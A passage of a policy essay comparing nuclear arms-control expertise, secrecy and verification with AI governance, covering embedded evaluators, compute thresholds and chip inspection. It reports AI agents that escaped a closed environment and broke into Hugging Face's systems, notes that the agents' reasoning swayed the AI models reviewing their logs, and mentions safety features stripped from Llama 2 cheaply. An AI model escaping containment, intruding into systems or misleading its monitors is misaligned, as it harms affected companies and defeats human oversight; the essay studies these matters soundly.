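Faster training may produce people who have neither deep knowledge nor standing. Someone on a three-month fellowship learns the vocabulary, but a minister has little reason to prefer that person's opinion to a company's, and a foreign delegation has even less. The GSE's members had both knowledge and standing. Dahlman chaired the group from 1983 until it ended, then led the treaty organisation's work on verification for ten years. He spent his entire career at one Swedish research institute, according to the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*.

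Such people proved valuable in late 1995, when the negotiators had almost settled the list of stations. China asked for an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, Russia refused, and the chairman called a break. Working with NORSAR's staff at home, Ringdal and his colleague Svein Mykkeltveit proposed a seismic station on the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen, which could also pick up waves that had travelled through the sea. Jan Mayen is now one of the treaty's auxiliary stations. The proposal required detailed knowledge of seismology and two people whom the other delegations had known for years. Ringdal and his colleagues say that disputes over the third global test were generally easy to settle because the members had come to trust one another.

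No short course can supply that, and AI governance will need some people like Dahlman. They would need long-term jobs more than long courses. Dahlman built his standing by staying at one institute and returning to the same meetings, and an AI specialist could do the same while relearning the technology every few months. This is hard in the United States, where the 2025 dismissals at the nuclear weapons agency showed how quickly a seemingly secure job can disappear. A field-builder who has to choose should probably fund a few people to stay for ten years before funding many ten-month visits.

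The fast pace of AI development may also help experts earn a reputation sooner. The seismologists ran three global tests in twenty years. A tester at a government institute might publicly assess dozens of models in five years, and others could see how often those assessments were right. They could do so only if someone can find out how the models behaved in use, and developers hold most of that information.

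## Access to knowledge when little is formally classified

The company that runs an AI model owns the records of how the model behaved and decides who reads them. Nuclear experts faced secrecy too, but in the United States a law defined what was secret, and officials decided who could see it. That system kept most scientists out, but it let some university professors read the government's files lawfully and then tell the government it was wrong. AI has no such system. In 2026 a few companies began to give outsiders access, on terms that the two sides negotiate contract by contract.

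### Secrecy by statute

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. Since a revision in 1954, it has covered the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. This information is secret unless the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it counts as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

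In 1979 the U.S. government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing a general account of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics, had worked it out from published sources and interviews. A federal judge barred publication. Six months later a newspaper ran a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine that nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it is created.

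A clearance was the lawful way to see classified information. An agency or one of its contractors has to sponsor each applicant by stating that the person needs the information for a job, and investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Even then, a cleared person may see only what the work requires. These rules excluded nearly all foreigners and most academics. A clearance also gave people credibility. When a cleared physicist told a senator that a weapon would not work, officials could not reply that the physicist had never seen the evidence.

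The best example is JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. Its few dozen members keep their university posts, hold clearances and work together for several weeks each summer on questions from government sponsors. They choose their own new members, so an agency that dislikes their conclusions cannot easily fill the group with people who agree with it.

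In 1995 the Clinton administration was deciding what kind of nuclear test ban to seek, and some officials in the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep the right to small explosions. The Department of Energy asked JASON whether tests were needed. A panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, which included several weapons designers, studied the classified evidence. It concluded that the country could stay confident in its weapons without testing them, provided it kept inspecting and studying them, and that very small explosions would add little. President Clinton announced the same month that he would seek a ban on tests of every size. He also had diplomatic reasons, but the panel had removed the strongest technical objection. A physicist without a clearance might have reached the panel's conclusion but could not have checked it against the weapons' records.

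JASON still depended on a government sponsor. The Pentagon let its contract with the group lapse in 2019, and JASON survived because the agency responsible for nuclear weapons began sponsoring it. Clearance holders must also let officials review what they write on related subjects, often for life, and some analysts preferred to work without a clearance.

### What outsiders could learn anyway

In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began publishing reference books on nuclear weapons that its researchers compiled from public records such as budget papers and congressional hearings. In 1986 the group agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the test site at Semipalatinsk, two years before the official joint experiment there. The Soviet Union had paused its testing, so the instruments recorded earthquakes and background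 noise, but these recordings gave independent seismologists their own data on how waves travel through the rock there. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California found about 120 new missile silos in China on commercial satellite images.

These analysts relied on evidence that governments could not hide. Explosions shake the ground in other countries, missile silos are visible from above, and legislatures publish what they spend on bombers. Officials could always hint that secret evidence pointed the other way, and sometimes it did. But they could not cut off the analysts' access to evidence, because they had not granted it.

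### Is AI knowledge open?

AI appears far more open than nuclear weapons ever were. Researchers publish thousands of papers, and some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone with enough computing power can run it, alter it and study its internal structure. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, roughly the time METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. Physicists without a clearance never had comparable access to warheads, so in this respect it is easier to start training experts in AI than it was in arms control.

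Developers protect their training data, methods and model designs as trade secrets, which are easier to justify than classification. An official who classifies a document is supposed to believe that releasing it would damage national security, whereas a company only needs to show that the information has value because competitors lack it and that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees sign non-disclosure agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the clause. Developers also use some unreleased models internally, and by 2026 they were restricting some dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, to approved users.

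Some AI testing is now formally classified too. Since 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. This work must be secret because the questions and correct answers are Restricted Data, so an AI safety researcher without a clearance can't judge how well the tests were done.

Studying open-weight models also reveals nothing about how a company behaves. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Testing the finished product misses both the internal use and the controls. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to be an embedded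 evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside a frontier developer with access to its unreleased models and records. But the events of July 2026 support the argument.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That month OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI then gave three outsiders access: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

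OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They also used AI models to help read the logs, but Wijk said the agents' reasoning often swayed these models, so the job needed more human reading time than six days allowed.

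OpenAI redacted non-public information from the 91-page report. METR and Redwood say that they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they also told readers that their decisions about drafting and redaction took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. American air crash investigators don't have this worry, because the law requires them to investigate whether or not the airline agrees.

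Despite its limits, the report laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth. A few days of access gave the public facts that work on open models could not have produced.

### The September pledges and what became of them

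In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". Later that month the chief executives of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but contains no rules on how evaluators should work.

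The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

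Ten days later Anthropic announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows that information to trusted outsiders and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the most open and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the most restricted. SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

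OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organisation's terms.

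| Evaluator and host | Scale | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged papers and model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, plus talks with approved employees | Two reports. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
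| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Its own report, after redactions, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks, rightly it seems, that the programme may satisfy the White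 House accord but not Altman's promise.

On paper, Anthropic's terms for METR are considerably better. They will face a harder test when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep quiet. Anthropic's first announced partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, is more awkward. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess, but *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which ties part of Accenture's business to the company it evaluates.

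### A clearance compared with a contract

Clearances and evaluators' contracts both give a few people access to secrets and require confidentiality in return. They differ in who grants access, how access ends, and what insiders may say.

Governments grant security clearances under rules that apply to everyone who needs one, whereas frontier AI developers choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and decides every request for more access, though Transluce has kept the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The nuclear system was not neutral, because the government decided who could criticise its own weapons. But JASON itself, rather than the laboratories whose claims it examined, chose its members.

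Governments have withdrawn clearances for bad reasons. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Many scientists considered the proceedings a disgrace, but the commission held a hearing and published the transcript, so historians can see how it treated him. An AI evaluator whose pilot ends has no right to a hearing, and nobody has to describe the ending as a punishment. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

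The comparison is less one-sided on speech. A cleared scientist who publishes Restricted Data can go to prison, while an evaluator who breaks a contract risks a lawsuit and the loss of future work. METR can also complain in public about a redaction, which a cleared scientist could rarely do. But a cleared scientist could give a full account to other cleared people outside the laboratory, including members of Congress on the committees that oversaw it. Under the OpenAI pilot, Transluce's unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but still part of OpenAI's structure. No regulator or legislator receives a copy under the terms Transluce has published.

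A cleared insider could also argue in public from unclassified facts. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who both had clearances, explained in Scientific American how an attacker could defeat missile defences. Readers knew that they had seen the secret evidence and still held this view. An embedded evaluator could gain similar authority, though it would take years and several reports that proved correct.

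In AI, employees may know more than any visitor. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outside investigators. He says the company told him he had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels, including the messaging app Signal. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential.

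The conclusions that the remaining staff draw from the dismissals matter more for evaluators. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers worry that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak". Von Arx says employees help an outsider find blind spots. If Apollo's team can talk freely only to approved employees, and those employees are nervous, the team will mostly get answers to questions it already knew to ask.

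### What the law adds

OpenAI has a policy on retaliation and on reporting outside the company, but it can rewrite that policy. State law is more binding but narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for addressing the gravest risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. It does not protect them if they tell METR or a newspaper. The act also requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. An earlier California bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

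Prosecutors can get more information than evaluators because a court can order a company to hand over documents, a power that none of the evaluators' contracts gives them. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits are slow and come after the harm. In Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants to require developers to report such incidents, which he says is still voluntary.

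These laws suggest a need for a kind of expert that the nuclear model did not require. An attorney general who receives an engineer's warning needs someone on staff who can tell whether the engineer is right. Placing one technical fellow in that office might achieve more than placing a fifth fellow in Washington.

### Warnings about relying on secrecy

Past attempts at secrecy give limited support to proposals to hide much more AI knowledge so that the most dangerous parts stay in as few hands as possible. The researcher Katja Grace concluded, in work that Hatz reviews, that Leo Szilard's prewar campaign for secrecy among physicists had at best limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite very tight security. He argues that even with security like that at Los Alamos, a secret AI project would leak its key ideas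 at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety research. Ord therefore rejects plans that put off safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready. The same reasoning applies to training, since experts who will work during the leader's short lead must be trained before it begins.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, worry more about what secrecy does to the people who keep it. By Hatz's account, they argue that it can severely damage an organisation's ability to think through a decision and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, they are more cautious, describing secrecy's likely role as important and "perhaps harmful". They add that technical experts may play a critical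 part but need to be politically savvy. Embedded evaluators who both negotiate redactions and brief journalists need the same skill.

Trade secrecy may do more damage to a community of experts than classification did. A JASON member could apply what he learned in one summer's study to the next, and cleared scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos could check each other's work. AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. These rules are understandable, because a model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a rival. But they may prevent the people best placed to compare two companies' safety practices from discussing them with each other.

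JASON worked because a sponsor outside the group wanted its advice and could give it access to the files. The closest counterpart to that sponsor in AI is the European Commission's AI Office. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models with access to their source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The British and American AI institutes still need a developer's consent. Congress and the British Parliament could give them similar powers and let them bring in a standing group of outside academics under a duty of confidence. Until then, evaluators in both countries will have to work under contracts. Foundations can improve those contracts by paying evaluators instead of leaving companies to do so, and by funding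 only evaluators who publish their terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that developers' pledges may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Some signs of failure would appear within a year, such as a growing list of refused requests or a company that never changes a plan because of what its evaluators found.

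## Computer chips as a substitute for fissile material

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. The IAEA's inspectors are better placed, partly because treaties let them in and partly because they have plutonium and uranium to count. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so many people who work on AI treaties hope inspectors could count chips instead.

### How inspectors learned to count

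The IAEA measures its work against a "significant quantity" of plutonium, set at 8 kg, which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb after allowing for waste in manufacture. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer could manage with less, but the figure has stayed the same for decades. About three-quarters of the plutonium would still be there in 10,000 years.

Because inspectors have a fixed amount to look for, much of their job is bookkeeping. Each plant sends the IAEA an itemised list of the type, quantity, location and form of its nuclear material (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. If a plant began the year with 300 kg of plutonium, received 100 kg and shipped 90 kg, it should have 310 kg. If inspectors find 309 kg, the missing kilogram may be dust in the pipes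 or an error in the scales. If they find 302 kg, the missing 8 kg is enough for a bomb.

Most of the techniques are simple. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists counting, tape measures and tipping cans to test their weight. Inspectors also carry radiation detectors, send samples to laboratories, put tamper-evident seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. A can of plutonium weighs the same in every country, so the agency can teach all its inspectors the same methods and check one inspector's result by sending another. Measurement is less effective in very large plants, where a small percentage error can be a large amount of material. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity, so inspectors there have to rely more on seals and cameras.

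Accounting for declared material also proved insufficient. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the agency learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons in buildings next to the ones its inspectors had been visiting. Under the agreements of the time, inspectors checked what a country declared and had little power to look for anything else. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and swab surfaces for stray particles. Safeguards staff had to learn to read satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

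Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still depend heavily on outside intelligence. Baker counts four countries where the agency investigated what proved to be secret nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it was using special powers from the UN Security Council. A course that taught chip inspectors only to count chips would therefore repeat the agency's mistake of the 1980s.

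### The case for chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that governments can control AI through its hardware. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. A government can withhold chips from a buyer much more easily than data or a published method. Anyone can count chips and work out how many operations they perform. The supply chain is also narrow. Even Kahn and Horowitz, who reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers, agree that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. By contrast, each of the nuclear-related goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The UN Scientific Advisory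 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) also lists checks on computing power among the most promising ways to verify AI models.

Rules about AI chips need not affect most of the electronics industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were for AI data centres.

A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because data passes through the chip and comes out as a trained model. Methods for detecting uranium do not work on chips, which are not radioactive. Customs officers cannot find them with a radiation detector at a port, and inspectors cannot swab a wall to learn whether a room once held them.

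The other difference between chips and fissile material seems more serious. Scientists in many countries have known a good deal about how a nuclear bomb works for decades, but this has rarely been enough to build one, because they lacked the material. An AI model's weights, however, are a file, and someone who obtains it can skip the training run and needs only a small fraction of the chips to run the model.

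Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and Baker did most of his study as a contractor to OpenAI's policy research team. Chip controls would probably do less harm to a company that already owns many chips than to a newcomer. These researchers' claims about the supply chain are easy to check, though, and opponents of the nuclear model accept most of them.

Baker examined whether states could verify an AI treaty by studying three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, which the IAEA checks; American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on missiles, bombers and warheads, which the two sides checked by satellite and later by inspection; and test bans, which sensors check from a distance. In each group, the strongest widely used system has no known major failure and caught the few known serious attempts to cheat. Weaker early versions missed some. Baker acknowledges that this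 record would not include cheating that stayed secret.

He concludes that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators managed, but only for AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check a chip without exposing its owner's data or models, and governments would have to start with a limited system whose powers they could extend later. The IAEA's safeguards initially covered only research reactors, then expanded to all declared nuclear sites in the 1960s and to undeclared ones in many countries in the 1990s.

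Baker's second preparation would also be a good way to train people, though he does not discuss training. Under one missile treaty, 30 monitors at a time lived beside a missile factory in the other country and checked anything leaving it that was large enough to hide a banned missile. A voluntary scheme to count chips in a few data centres would give the first AI inspectors similar practice while little depended on the result. Organisers would know within a year whether the inspectors' counts matched the operators' records.

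### How many chips?

Nvidia's H100, the chip Sastry and colleagues use in their cost estimate, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, one chip performs roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was 10^26 operations. Completing a run of that size in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, or about 43,000 if they reach only 30% of peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume.

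The same order set a separate threshold for the largest data centres, a peak of 10^20 operations a second. The 32,000 chips have a combined peak about a third as high. A developer could therefore have done a reportable training run in a data centre below the threshold. It would still have had to report the run, but anyone whose job is to check AI rules needs to notice such gaps.

The bigger difficulty is that the number of chips needed, 32,000, falls over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with fewer operations. This is known as algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, about 3,600 chips are enough two years later. If it falls sixfold a year, about 900 are enough, and at eight chips to a server they fit into little more than a hundred machines. At the same rates, the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium would shrink in two years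 to about 900 g or 220 g.

Estimates of the actual rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold improvement each year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a cautious assumption and cites an estimate of about sixfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports a range from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has the widest spread. It compares individual models directly and finds yearly falls from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable because there was so little data. The table starts from 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

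| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 times | *From AGI to ASI*, cautious assumption | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 5,400 | 900 |
| 10 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 3,200 | 320 |
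| 60 times | Barnett, high end | 540 | 9 |

The table leaves out improvements in chips. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, according to *From AGI to ASI*, so the cost of a given ability falls faster than the number of operations it requires.

The decline might slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may have come from growth in computing power rather than from separate inventions. Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both helped mainly in large runs. If that is right, a cap on large runs would also slow the discovery of ways around the cap, and a cheat with a few hundred chips would gain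 less than the table suggests. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation and covers only one stage of training language models.

The difficulty of inspection also depends on which models inspectors are looking for. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meanwhile, the compute needed for any particular ability goes down. Sastry and colleagues expect a few well-funded developers to keep building the strongest models, and those models will stay visible as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones. Monitoring only the frontier is therefore fairly easy, but making sure that nobody reaches a particular dangerous ability gets harder every year.

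Inspectors could do a version of the plutonium balance with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips have done, let inspectors check the entries, and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips above can do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26, inspectors would have to account for at least 68% of the chips' time. Two years later, if the same ability needed a ninth of the compute, they would have to account for 96%. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, they would have to account for 99%.

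Fissile material controls worked because they relied on a fixed quantity, and AI has no such quantity. The nearest replacement is a limit that somebody recalculates on a schedule. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year, which implies a permanent office that can make the estimate. An out-of-date limit would be the earliest sign that the system was failing.

### Other ways round a limit on chips

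Smuggling is the most familiar of these. Kahn and Horowitz cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to trace through supply chains or financial intelligence. Smuggling 900 chips is also much easier than smuggling 32,000.

Model weights are even easier to move than chips. Barnett puts the files of the largest openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few. A government that deleted a dangerous model could probably not prove it to a rival, because inspectors cannot show that no copies remain, whereas they can at least watch a country hand over its plutonium.

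AI models can gain abilities after training. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it run for longer, although Barnett notes that reaching dangerous abilities this way might still require a large cluster.

Small specialised models may never come near the limit. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which about 32 of the chips in the example could perform. Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. Rules that covered models this small would also cover many harmless projects, so it is probably better to apply controls at a later step, such as by screening orders for custom DNA.

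A developer might also split one large run between several small sites. Scher and Thiergart suspect that sites of 5,000 chips could do this, so they would have inspectors track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They also propose limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but a shared training run requires too much for it to contribute usefully.

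Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Scher and Thiergart did when they wrote. The institute wants governments to be able to stop advanced AI development, so it has an obvious interest in saying that time is short. But Barnett's ranking of what governments could undo still seems reasonable. They could fix a subverted monitoring system, but recovering chips that had spread widely would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a model would be almost impossible.

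Export controls are the existing test of whether governments can restrict access to chips, and the limits have changed with trade policy as well as with technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it in effect blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, again for a share. Governments have not renegotiated the 8 kg figure for plutonium in this way. Kahn and Horowitz think such controls can at best delay China, because they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain. The officials who enforce the rules therefore need to understand chips and trade law, and to relearn both when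 the policy changes.

### Who would do the counting?

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, started a workshop in Berkeley, California, on how to verify future AI agreements. About 40 people came, including independent researchers and staff from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits. They mostly agreed on a basic design in which the country under inspection declares what its data centre is computing. Inspectors attach their own devices to the network there, and a separate group of computers, which can send very little out of the building, checks the declaration against what the devices record. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and inspectors can add the devices to existing data centres.

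In 2023 Baker put his hopes in mechanisms inside the chips. Three years later the favoured equipment was outside them, so demand had shifted from chip designers to network engineers. If a foundation had funded a few doctorates on secure chip design in 2023, that design would have fallen out of favour by the time the students graduated, though their security skills would still apply.

The participants thought the field was short of both people and money. The skills they wanted were mostly in engineering: reprogrammable chips, data-centre networks, optical links, cryptography, hardware security and the large computer systems that train AI models. They also wanted engineers who build equipment for high-speed trading firms, independent hackers, salespeople, investors, grantmakers and managers. Their list included a short group of arms control veterans, diplomats, technology policy researchers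 and people who know the Chinese AI world. Nobody had counted vacancies, but this recruiting list is a fair guide to what the people building the equipment think they lack.

A veteran of nuclear inspections would find some of the work familiar.

| Task | Nuclear version | Chip version | What a veteran already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count declared items | Cans, fuel rods, missiles | Chips in racks, by serial number | Nearly everything |
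| Show that nobody touched them between visits | Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras on servers and monitoring devices | Most of it |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellite images, trade records, tips | The same, plus power use and chip shipments | Most of it |
| Protect the host's secrets | Soft covers over warheads during a count | Encryption and sealed computers | The principle, but little of the engineering |
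| Measure the thing that matters | Weight, radiation, laboratory samples | What a chip has been computing | Very little |
| Set the limit | 8 kg of plutonium | A number of operations that needs regular revision | Very little |

Governments could start soon on the work in the first three rows. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in, but that most of the technical methods need years of research. Because access can often substitute for missing technology, former safeguards inspectors are more valuable in the next few years than the workshop's list suggests, and they could probably teach newcomers to count chips in weeks. The work in the last two rows needs people who have trained large models, most of whom work for the companies under inspection.

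Krawec reached a similar result starting from nuclear safeguards. She reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and discussed three in detail. She rates the agency's database of public information, which does not involve fissile material, as the most feasible to adapt. It collects news reports, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating because it depends on the goodwill of developers. She rates an itemised list of a data centre's hardware, the tool most like plutonium accounting, lowest because it needs an international body with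 the power to demand it.

These are one person's judgements, and nobody has tried the tools on AI. But Krawec's own background is a small piece of evidence about training. She has lectured at a US national laboratory on the IAEA's use of public sources, and an AI safety fellowship paid for the study. The study produced a proposal that a foundation could fund next month. People who maintained the proposed database would also learn the investigative half of an inspector's job, which no treaty has to authorise.

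The gap in expertise is hardest to fill in China. The workshop's participants judged that mainland China had a young but growing AI safety community and essentially no community working on treaty verification. The Soviet government could believe the 1988 result from Nevada because its own scientists had measured it. The Chinese government would have no such reason to trust a monitoring device that only American and European engineers understand. Chinese inspectors would also have to check the device for hidden weaknesses before their government let it into a data centre.

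The participants disagreed about whether a working system would change leaders' minds. Some thought it would, because the usual argument against slowing down is that the other side would not. Others replied that governments now think the benefits of racing outweigh the risks, and that better inspection would not change that. Experts who can run a system both sides accept would be useful in either case, since a government that changed its mind would want one quickly, and the seismologists needed years to agree on theirs. A funder could start by paying Chinese and Western engineers to attack the same prototype and compare what they find. If no Chinese engineers took part in several years of demonstrations, only the Western side would have any reason to trust the resulting device.

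## Biosecurity as the closer precedent

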